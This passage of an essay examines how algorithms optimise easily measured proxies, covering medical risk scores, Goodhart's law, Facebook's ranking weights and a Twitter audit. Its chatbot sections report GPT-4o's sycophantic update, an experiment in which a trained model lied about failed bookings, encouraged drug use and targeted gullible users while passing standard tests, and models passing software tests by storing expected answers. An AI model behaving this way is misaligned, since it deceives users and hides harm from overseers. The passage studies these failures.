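| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Even the cost model would have selected patients with more illness than those actually enrolled, although slightly fewer of them would have been Black. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules that the simulations ignored, and doctors may have known which patients were likely to benefit or willing to take part. But the doctors did little to correct the original algorithm's bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have made it 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance.

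The stronger evidence for algorithms comes from emergency rooms. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained a model to predict heart attacks and compared its predictions with doctors' testing decisions. Doctors tested many patients who were predictably low-risk and gained nothing from the test, but left some high-risk patients untested. They seemed to think about risk too simply and to give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

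Doctors can see things that aren't in the data, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not assume that the model was right whenever it disagreed with a doctor. According to slides from a conference of the NBER, an American economics research organisation, they looked at the results of tested patients and searched the later records of untested patients for signs of a missed heart attack. They also used the fact that more patients are tested on some hospital shifts than on others.

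A well-chosen label can also correct a bias in expert judgement. Slides published by the US National Academies describe a model that researchers trained to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays alone. Doctors grade these X-rays for severity, but the grades leave a large racial gap in pain unexplained, and a model trained to reproduce them would do the same. The model trained on reported pain produced scores that accounted for much of the gap, so the X-rays contained signs of pain that the grading system missed.

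Researchers could make these comparisons because they had evidence besides the disputed label, such as a later heart attack or a patient's own account of pain. Courts have no similar record of crimes that never led to an arrest. A risk score may still be better than a judge's unaided opinion, but comparing how well they predict rearrest won't show whether it is, because the score was built to predict rearrest, while the judge is supposed to consider crimes whether or not they lead to arrest.

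## Why does easily counted behaviour win over values that are hard to measure?

Courts predict rearrest and hospitals predict cost partly because somebody already keeps those records. Ntoutsi and colleagues see a general tendency, in which algorithms favour whatever is easy to quantify. They state the claim in a single sentence, but it depends on at least five premises:

1. A learning system can optimise only what somebody has recorded.
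2. Some kinds of behaviour are cheap to record, while others are expensive or impossible to record.
3. Nobody notices a system's mistakes about things that aren't in the data.
4. Institutions trust numbers and find them easier to defend than personal judgement.
5. Once a system is in use, people collect more data of the kind it needs.

### What gets recorded

The first premise is true almost by definition, because a quantity that appears in neither the features nor the label can't affect how training adjusts a model. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of essay-marking software, which at least 22 American states use. It mainly measures sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar, and can't assess creativity. It gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish that contains enough sophisticated words.

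A quality the software doesn't record won't necessarily suffer, though, because it may be related to one the software does record. If creative pupils also tended to write longer sentences, for example, the software would favour them without measuring creativity.

There is good evidence that how easily data can be recorded influences what people study. Tufekci (2014), in *Big Questions for Social Media Big Data*, looked at the 72 full papers presented at a leading social media conference in 2013. Almost half relied mainly or only on data from Twitter, which fewer than 20% of Americans used. Only about 5% were about Facebook, the largest platform, and Facebook's own data scientists co-wrote nearly all of those. More than half of Facebook's users kept their profiles private, compared with fewer than 10% of Twitter's. Tweets were also short and simply structured, which made them easy to process.

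Tufekci compares Twitter to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it breeds quickly and survives well in a laboratory. An animal that copes well with captivity is relatively insensitive to its surroundings, so biologists who study it may overrate genes and underrate the environment. On Twitter, people can follow someone who doesn't follow them back, which helps news pass between separate communities. A researcher who studied only Twitter might conclude that all social media works this way. Even a perfectly representative sample of adults using Twitter wouldn't correct the mistake, because the site shapes how they behave.

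But Facebook's records were as numerical as Twitter's, and outsiders couldn't get them. The conference papers therefore show a preference for accessible data. Ntoutsi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that worsens the preference for measurable behaviour.

Introna and Wood (2004) show in *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance* that institutions can also make one kind of data easier to collect than another. Police normally take fingerprints only from people they suspect of a crime, but public offices collect photographs for driving licences, passports and library cards. A camera can also capture a face without the person's knowledge. How easy something is to record therefore depends on laws, existing files and who controls the data, as well as on the behaviour itself, and often something is hard to measure only because nobody has yet paid to measure it.

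### Mistakes that the data can't reveal

In 2013, large protests began over the future of Gezi Park in Istanbul. Use of the 20 main protest hashtags on Twitter rose steeply on 30 May and had dropped off by 3 June. Tufekci interviewed hundreds of protesters and found that people were still discussing the protests but had stopped using the hashtags. Once everyone knew the topic, a hashtag only used up scarce characters. Anyone who saw only the hashtag counts would have mistaken this change for a decline in the protests or in people's interest.

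Some users also avoided detection on purpose. They criticised people without naming them, or posted a picture of someone's words instead of a quotation that software could trace. Tufekci followed a sample of 200 Turkish users and found more than 300 such pictures in one hour.

An analyst who tests a model on more hashtag data will never find these mistakes, but someone who collects different evidence can. Thomas and Uminsky describe a similar discrepancy in England's emergency departments in the 2000s. Official figures showed that staff saw 90% of patients within four hours, but when researchers surveyed patients, only 69% said they had been seen that quickly. The third premise is therefore true of tests that use the system's own kind of data, but not of all tests.

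### Do people trust numbers too much?

The historian Theodore Porter has argued that officials rely on numbers most when outsiders distrust their judgement, because a calculation looks impersonal. A related worry is that numbers lead people to neglect facts that can't be quantified. American legal scholars debated this around 1970, after some suggested that juries use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

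Suppose police find a palm print on a knife that somebody used to kill a person. The print matches the defendant's, and one person in 1,000 has a print like it. Before hearing about the print, a juror thinks there is a 25% chance that the defendant was the killer. If a guilty defendant would certainly leave a print, and an innocent one would match only by coincidence, the new probability is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.001 × 0.75) = 0.997.

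This ignores the possibility that a guilty defendant wore gloves, and the possibility that the real killer framed an innocent one by leaving the defendant's own knife at the scene. If each has a probability of 10%, the result is

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.101 × 0.75) = 0.75.

Nobody has evidence for either 10% figure, so people may be tempted to leave both out, which amounts to setting them to zero. A juror who has heard "99.7%" may then find it hard to give the missing possibilities enough weight, though this is a prediction about jurors, not an experimental result.

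Introna and Wood describe a case in which people may have trusted a machine too much. A facial recognition system at Fresno's airport in California raised a false alarm for about one passenger in 750. One passenger it wrongly flagged was a man who, according to an executive at the system's supplier, looked as if he might be from the Middle East. The FBI detained him, so he missed his flight and had to spend the night in a hotel. Introna and Wood suggest that because alarms were rare, the staff assumed this one must be significant. But the agents might have held him because of his appearance alone, so we can't tell from this case whether the cause was trust in the machine or ordinary prejudice.

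There is also evidence that institutions sometimes reject numbers. Police in Tampa, Florida, abandoned a facial recognition system that produced many false alarms and, as far as anyone could tell, never identified a wanted person. Employers often ignore numbers too. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages even when they could measure output and workers would respond to incentives. For example, a magazine may pay freelance writers by the word but its staff reporters a salary. The fourth premise is therefore true of some institutions and numbers, but not in general.

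### Does using a system lead to more data collection?

Ntoutsi and colleagues cite Introna and Wood for the idea that algorithms encourage tracking and surveillance. Introna and Wood do predict that facial recognition will contribute to "surveillance creep", the gradual spread of surveillance to new uses. They point out that the technology is cheap and that operators can add it to existing cameras without anyone noticing.

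But they did not measure any such spread, and note that too few systems were in operation for a detailed study. They also attribute much of the industry's growth to public fear and lobbying after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If so, politics created the demand for the data, and the algorithms helped meet it. Predictive policing is a better example of the fifth premise, because the software sends officers to places where they then produce more records. Of the five premises, this one has the least direct support as a general rule.

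### When choosing by a number does harm

Even if all five premises were true, they wouldn't show that unmeasured values get worse. Suppose a school is hiring teachers. It knows *m*, how much each applicant has raised pupils' test scores, but not *u*, how well the applicant makes pupils curious. The applicant's total value to the school is

*m* + *w* × *u*,

where *w* is the importance of curiosity relative to test scores. Suppose also that both qualities follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is *ρ*.

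Among applicants with the same *m*, the average *u* is *ρm*, so their average value is *m*(1 + *wρ*). The top 10% of applicants by test scores have an average *m* of 1.755. Hiring them instead of choosing at random therefore changes the average value of the school's new teachers by

1.755 × (1 + *wρ*).

| Correlation between the two qualities | Change in curiosity | Change in total value if *w* = 1 | Change in total value if *w* = 4 |
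|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.53 | +1.23 | −0.35 |
| 0 | 0 | +1.75 | +1.75 |
| 0.3 | +0.53 | +2.28 | +3.86 |

Hiring on test scores leaves the school worse off than hiring at random only if the two qualities conflict and the unmeasured one matters a lot. This happens when *wρ* is below −1, where *w* is the importance of the unmeasured quality relative to test scores and *ρ* is the correlation between the two. With a correlation of −0.3, the unmeasured quality has to be more than 3.3 times as important as test scores.

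If the two qualities are unrelated, the school gets teachers who are as good at inspiring curiosity as the average applicant. Nothing gets worse, but the school misses a large gain. With *w* = 4, it would gain 7.2 instead of 1.75 if it could see both qualities and choose the best 10% by total value. "Favouring" what is easy to measure can therefore mean neglecting the rest without damaging it, and Ntoutsi and colleagues don't say whether they mean neglect or damage.

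Stricter selection magnifies the result but never changes its direction. If the school hires only the top 1%, the multiplier rises from 1.755 to 2.665, and the loss in the table grows from 0.35 to 0.53. The direction stays the same because the formula assumes that the correlation is fixed, however strongly the school relies on test scores. The correlation may change once teachers know that their jobs depend on the scores.

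### When people work towards the number

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975. Several central banks had tried to control inflation by using a monetary measure that had moved reliably with it. In most cases, the relationship broke down once the measure became a target. This is known as Goodhart's law. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about social statistics in the 1970s, and added that using them as targets also corrupts the activity they are supposed to monitor.

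Thomas and Uminsky cite a paper by Manheim and Garrabrant that separates four effects often grouped under Goodhart's law. In the school example, they would look like this:

- A teacher's high score may be partly luck, so the best scorers are usually less good than they look.
- A relationship that holds for ordinary scores may fail for extreme ones.
- Scores and curiosity may both depend on something else, such as parents' support, so raising the scores does nothing for curiosity.
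- People may cheat.

People will go to great lengths to meet a target. To meet waiting-time targets in England, some hospitals cancelled operations so that staff could work in the emergency department. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. In American schools, staff in several states altered pupils' test scores. Altering scores can also harm honest teachers, because pupils whose previous teacher inflated their scores will seem to have got worse.

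Thomas and Uminsky argue that machine learning increases these risks because training consists of improving a measure. Their argument holds for a system whose choices affect the measure, such as one that picks videos to increase viewing time, but less so for a model that only predicts. A lender's model can't make borrowers repay by predicting that they will, so Goodhart's law becomes relevant only when someone acts on the predictions and people respond.

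### Why a bonus can make work worse

Holmstrom and Milgrom explained mathematically how rewarding one task can damage another. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer sees only imperfect measures of the results. With one measured task, the wage is a fixed amount plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of the measure, and the best contract maximises

*B* − *C* − ½*rα*²*σ*².

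Here *B* is the benefit of the work to the employer and *C* is the worker's cost of effort. The last term is the cost of making the worker's income depend on luck, which rises with the worker's dislike of risk (*r*) and the random error in the measure (*σ*²). The worker divides the effort to maximise the wage minus *C*.

A simplified example shows how the bonus can backfire. Suppose a teacher is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and will divide them between test practice and discussion however the school asks. If the benefit to the school is √(hours of test practice) + √(hours of discussion), the best division is 20 hours of each, which gives a benefit of 8.9.

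Now the school adds a bonus for test results. An hour of practice is no more tiring than an hour of discussion, but it pays more, so a teacher who cares only about pay and effort stops holding discussions. Forty hours of practice give a benefit of only 6.3. The school would be better off only if the bonus persuaded the teacher to work more than 80 hours a week. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their argument doesn't depend on the worker disliking risk.

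This effect depends on the tasks competing for the same time and attention. Their general result is that rewarding one activity becomes less worthwhile as competing activities get harder to measure. If discussion also improved test scores, or if the teacher cared about it for its own sake, the bonus would do less damage. Another solution is to separate the jobs, so that one teacher covers basic skills and can earn a bonus, while another teaches creative thinking for a fixed salary.

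The model helps explain why employers often pay fixed wages. If they know that a number leaves out something important, they may choose not to tie pay to it at all. Machine learning has no exact equivalent, because training needs something to optimise, but developers can make a system pursue its objective less strongly. Thomas and Uminsky mention a proposal for systems that choose at random among good options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. This would reduce the risk, but it would also lower the system's measured performance.

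### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens when a system keeps optimising an objective that omits something people care about. They illustrate their model with a recommender system that affects four things: advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of engagement (*B*), the diversity of content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*). The total value is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Users' attention and space on the screen are limited, which the model represents by requiring that

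*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100.

Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely difficult. The designers choose the sum of revenue and engagement quality as the objective. Suppose the system starts with little revenue and high well-being, and that none of the four quantities can fall below zero.

| *A* and *B* (each) | *C* and *D* (each) | Objective, *A* + *B* | Total value |
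|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective and the total value rise together at first, but the objective keeps rising after the total value peaks at 20. The system ends up worse than it started, unlike in the hiring formula, where stricter selection could never turn a gain into a loss. Someone who checked the system only while both were rising would find a strong positive correlation and conclude that the objective was a good proxy.

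Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives three conditions under which the loss has no limit. The system must optimise a fixed objective as far as possible, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall very low. The set of possible states with at least a given total value must also be compact, which here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. This typically holds when each extra unit of something brings less benefit or requires giving up more of everything else. If all three conditions hold, the total value eventually falls below any given level, whichever quantities the designers included and whichever method the system uses.

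The compactness condition matters because, without it, a system could, for example, trade well-being for revenue forever without reducing the total value. This would happen if each extra unit of revenue always reduced well-being by exactly one unit and people valued the two equally. In the table, the zero limit also stops the loss at 14.1.

The theorem doesn't establish how soon the harm begins, and few companies leave an objective unchanged forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep improving the outcome by regularly replacing the objective with one that covers the things they currently care about most. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. People must also know how much they currently care about each thing, so they still have to assess the values that the objective leaves out.

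### Are good proxies good enough?

One reply is that companies test their proxies and keep only those that work. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) describe such a test at Google in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*. Google wanted to increase the number of people who use a recommendation system each day, but most changes to the system affect that number too little to detect in a short experiment. The researchers used data from about 300 experiments to build a proxy from measures that respond more quickly, then tested it on more than 500 later ones.

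When a change had a statistically significant long-term effect on daily users, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term number of daily users. The proxy never pointed significantly in the wrong direction in these experiments, and in other analyses it did so in fewer than 1% of experiments.

This is strong evidence that one number can stand in for another. However, the number of daily users is also easy to count, and "long-term" here meant the last week of a 30-day experiment. The results don't show whether the proxy tracked anything like well-being. Zito and colleagues also found that the measures that responded most strongly in the short term tended to be less closely related to the long-term goal. The theorem assumes a fixed proxy, but they refit theirs every five or six months and check its effects against users who haven't received the changes.

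A proxy can also be almost entirely correct and still make a system behave very badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a system that chooses a sequence of actions and gets a small reward for a step that is useful only as a means to a goal. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the system can reach it only once every 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 points per step. If the designer mistakenly gives 5 points for each step spent at an intermediate stage, the system earns more by staying there and never reaching the goal. The proxy is wrong only at that stage, by a twentieth of the goal's value.

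This example was designed to fail, so it shows only that a small error can be enough to cause failure. People made a similar mistake at the American bank Wells Fargo, which valued lasting relationships with its customers and measured them by the number of products it sold to each one. Thomas and Uminsky report that employees under intense pressure to raise this number opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts.

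### Can surveys measure the rest?

Another reply is that people can easily be asked about many supposedly unmeasurable things. The survey of English patients showed what the official waiting times had not, and researchers trained a model on patients' reports of knee pain, which doctors' grades had partly missed. Organisations can also ask for judgements on several qualities. The law firm Clifford Chance used to base bonuses on billable hours alone, but switched to seven criteria, including mentoring, quality of work and integrity. Thomas and Uminsky cite the view that several measures are harder to manipulate than one, though they don't report how well the firm's change worked.

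A website records clicks from every visitor at almost no cost, but only some visitors will answer a survey, and they may not answer honestly. Managers whose pay depended on the answers would also have a reason to influence them.

Some outcomes also take too long to appear. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a talk by the economist Susan Athey, who pointed out that researchers can't wait ten years to learn whether an education programme raised people's earnings, so they need short-term measures that predict the later outcome. Athey also warned that improving a short-term measure sometimes makes the long-term outcome worse.

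Ntoutsi and colleagues' phrase "hard or even impossible to measure" covers two problems. Patients' experience of waiting was hard to measure only because someone had to pay for a survey. But a school deciding whom to hire can't measure a teacher's effect on how curious pupils will be at 40, however much it spends.

### What unmeasured judgement can hide

If an institution stops relying on a number, a person who may be prejudiced still has to make the decision. The sociologist Gary Marx suggested in 1995 that automated surveillance might make it possible to eliminate discrimination. Introna and Wood accept that police officers bring their prejudices to work, but argue that people know this and have developed ways to challenge an officer's decision. They think people examine technology less carefully because they assume it is neutral.

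That assumption is less common now than it was in 2004. Recorded scores are also easier to check for bias than unrecorded judgements. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the hospital's algorithm was biased because they had its scores for every patient. They could not have done the same for a doctor who kept no record of which patients they considered and why. In the hiring studies, models trained on past decisions also found strong candidates whom human screeners would have rejected.

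A school that stops paying teachers a bonus for test scores because tests don't measure curiosity may exchange one bias for another. If the head teacher judges which teachers inspire pupils, the head may see this quality more often in teachers of a similar age or background to their own. To check, the school would need to record the head's ratings, compare them across groups of teachers, and find other evidence of how curious the pupils had become.

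## What happens when feeds and chatbots are trained on what can be counted?

A head teacher can judge 30 teachers by getting to know them, without using a number. Social media companies have billions of posts to judge, and chatbot developers can't have staff read every reply a model writes during training, so both rely on things a computer can count. This makes their products a good test of whether the things nobody counts get worse.

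### How a feed turns reactions into a score

Most large platforms build a feed in much the same way, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A fast program first cuts the available posts to a few hundred. A model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in each of several ways. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and ranks the posts by their totals. It then makes some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the page.

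The model learns the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights. In the invented example below, a like counts as 1 and a comment as 30. The last two columns show the total when a reshare counts as 30, the weight Facebook used in 2018, and when it counts as 1.5, the weight it used in 2020.

| Post | Likes per 1,000 views | Comments | Reshares | Total, reshare = 30 | Total, reshare = 1.5 |
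|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's wedding photos | 80 | 4 | 1 | 230 | 201.5 |
| A political accusation | 20 | 4 | 6 | 320 | 149 |

Raising the weight moves the accusation ahead of the photos, although the predictions about users stay the same. With these numbers, the order switches when a reshare counts as much as 12 likes.

Platforms also choose which reactions to predict, and YouTube preferred the one that was easiest to record. In 2016, its researchers explained that they trained its system on whether people finished videos, even though they also had thumbs-up ratings and surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more data on viewing. Narayanan estimates that someone who uses TikTok for an hour a day leaves records on over half a million videos in four years.

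### Facebook's changing weights

Facebook adopted a score of this kind in 2018 and called it "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen ties between friends and improve users' well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

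A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment or reshare 30. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The fall in comments slowed, and in tests the number of daily users mostly improved. But when the company surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse. Its researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the change.

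Some of this evidence is weak. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate. The head of BuzzFeed complained that the new system rewarded divisive posts, but BuzzFeed had just lost 13% of its traffic. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in 2017, before the new ranking. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing since long before social media.

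Facebook's own tests are better evidence, because they changed one part of the formula. The score gave extra weight to posts that people were likely to reshare in long chains. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it if it noticeably reduced meaningful social interactions.

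The company also kept revising the weights. Shortly before the 2018 launch, an employee warned that counting emoji reactions five times as much as likes could favour controversial posts, according to documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. In September 2020 Facebook approved a weight of zero for the angry face and two for "love". It had already cut the weight of reshares to 1.5, but comments still counted heavily. Narayanan suspects that the weight on comments also helped divisive posts, which attract comments, but no published data can show whether it did. In the table, if the accusation drew ten comments per 1,000 views instead of four, its total would be 329 and it would return to the top.

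In early 2021 Facebook tried to measure something closer to its stated goals. It surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to predict their answers. When it moved the "bad" posts down, users saw less objectionable material but opened the app less often, so the company switched to a weaker version. Facebook had a measure of what users thought was good for the world, but gave priority to how often they opened the app. Ntoutsi and colleagues' explanation, that algorithms favour what is easy to quantify, doesn't cover this case, which had more to do with what the company wanted.

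### The audit of Twitter

*Automating Automaticity*, by Agan and colleagues, measured whose posts Facebook ranked higher. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), examined the content of posts on Twitter, now called X. At the time, Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

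In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which feed each came from. The study compared each person's two feeds with each other, so the differences can't simply reflect who chose to follow angrier accounts. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

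The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings varied.

| What users rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| How the reader felt about political opponents | −0.17 |
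| How happy the tweet made the reader | +0.12 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a random tweet from the engagement feed would be angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time, but users would want it more only about 52% of the time. Users wanted the political tweets in the engagement feed less than those in the chronological feed.

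The audit covers a single moment for each user. It didn't assign people to one feed or the other for weeks, so it can't show whether the ranking changes their politics. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that tested for such a change over up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political groups. The audit's participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

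### What users get from the ranking

Some results favour engagement ranking. Across all tweets, people liked the engagement feed slightly more, and it made them a little happier as well as angrier. Twitter's own experiments had shown that it led people to spend more time on the site. Facebook found that after its 2018 change, users considered posts from close contacts more meaningful and trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances.

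Ranking also helps users cope with the number of posts. Instagram reported that by 2016, just before it stopped showing posts in chronological order, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. A ranked feed can also show people material that would otherwise be hard to find. Narayanan's example is restaurant reviews for Princeton, a town too small to support an account devoted to them. But a platform could provide many of these benefits with a ranking that doesn't reward comments and reshares.

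### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also ranked about 20 tweets for each person by whether that person had said they wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. These feeds contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed and made readers happier.

However, almost all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the feeds contained fewer tweets from political opponents. On Facebook, by contrast, users' ratings favoured their own racial or religious group less than the ranking did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be more deliberate than other kinds of group preference, in which case asking people to think first won't remove it. The researchers had few tweets to choose from, and the engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so a larger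 pool might have included polite opponents whom people were willing to read.

The reordered feeds therefore served one unmeasured value but harmed another, since people got more of what they asked for but saw less of what the other side thought. Asking individuals can't settle how much that matters, because a divided public affects everyone.

Ordinary testing has the same limitation. To judge a new ranking, a platform gives it to some users and compares them with the rest. This works well for measuring effects on the users themselves, if the test lasts long enough. Facebook found, for example, that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. But if a ranking damages an election, both groups live under the resulting government, so comparing them would not reveal the damage.

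### How a thumbs-up trains a chatbot

Chatbots now have a similar button. After a language model has learned from web text, its developer asks it to write replies to many prompts and gives each reply a reward, a number meant to reflect its quality. Training then makes replies with high rewards more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reward combines signals such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, each with a different weight.

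The weight given to each measure matters as much in training a chatbot as it does in a feed. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the developer's main quality measure and gets a thumbs-up from 50% of users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and gets a thumbs-up from 90%. If users' ratings make up a fifth of the reward and the quality measure makes up the rest, the honest reply earns 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If users' ratings make up half, the flattering reply earns 0.75 and the honest one 0.65, so training will make the model more flattering.

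User ratings of chatbot replies are free to the developer, which would otherwise have to pay people to judge the replies. But these ratings reflect only what the user noticed at the time. Someone who is told that a poor business plan is brilliant may rate the reply highly, then lose money on the plan a year later.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

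Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had no figures to support this, and none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

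This is good evidence that a company can trust numbers over judgement even when it has both, but weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up button. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and described its explanation as an early assessment. The company started withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. It also added tests for sycophancy and promised to block future releases if testers' impressions were bad, even when the figures looked good.

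### Finding the users who can be fooled

An experiment can isolate the effect of user ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They chose situations in which some people might reward bad behaviour.

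Within a few rounds, the model learned to earn approval in harmful ways. When users wanted support for taking drugs or using violence, it encouraged them. When a booking failed because of a technical error the user couldn't see, it claimed the booking had gone through. It also agreed with political opinions, however extreme. The same happened with Gemma-2, another family of models.

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users would reward it. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and treated everyone else properly.

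Training a chatbot on user approval can teach it to flatter only the users who prefer flattery. Suppose 98% of users approve of 80% of honest replies and 20% of flattering ones, and the other 2% do the reverse. A model that is always honest gets approval 78.8% of the time, and one that always flatters gets it 21.2% of the time. A model that flatters only the 2% and is honest with everyone else gets approval 80% of the time. This is just 1.2 points more than constant honesty, but training favours even small gains in approval.

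The harm is also hard to detect, because an average over all users would barely change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

No real people took part. In the main version, the descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers removed these hints, but the experiment can't show how many real users behave like this or how often commercial models exploit them.

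### Answers that a computer can check

A wrong proof can't get past a proof checker by being pleasing to read. If a model writes 1,000 attempted proofs of a theorem and ten are correct, the checker can find those ten without human help, and training can then make the reasoning in them more likely. To do the same with 1,000 research proposals, someone would have to read them all, fund many of them and wait to see which ones produced useful results.

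That is why this kind of training has brought large gains in mathematics and coding. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that this training is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

Some checkable tasks suit this kind of training much better than others. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Kruer (2026) says the best possible case is a theorem like the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had examined the statement for decades, it translated easily into the proof language Lean, and Lean's designers had built its checker to resist faulty proofs. Software tests are easier to get around. If a test tries a program on three inputs, a model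 can pass by writing a program that just stores the three right answers.

Kruer argues that only a precise task description written by experts can prevent this, and that writing one can cost more than doing the task. Kruer says a typical computer processor design project has about three specification and testing engineers for every design engineer.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that AI models have uneven abilities because they lack data on certain brain functions. These functions, such as judging one's own knowledge or adapting to a new situation, influence what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. They argue that current tests largely fail to measure these functions and that no large datasets exist from which models could learn them. This extends Kleinberg and Mullainathan's inversion problem from what people want to how they think,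 but it is still a proposal that nobody has tested by training a model on such data.

### Is there a growing chasm?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got similar results, according to Newsroom America. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

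These results show a gap, but a single round of tests can't show that it is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives figures from more than one date. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and forecasters have used its results to estimate the longest tasks AI can complete. At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data supported and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. However, this compares benchmarks with real work, much of which companies can also check automatically.

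Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that models can be worse at a task and still improve at it quickly. Todd reports rapid gains on many tasks that are hard to check. In one test, experts and models score more than 1,000 arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, the models should agree with the experts by 2028 as closely as the experts agree with each other. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

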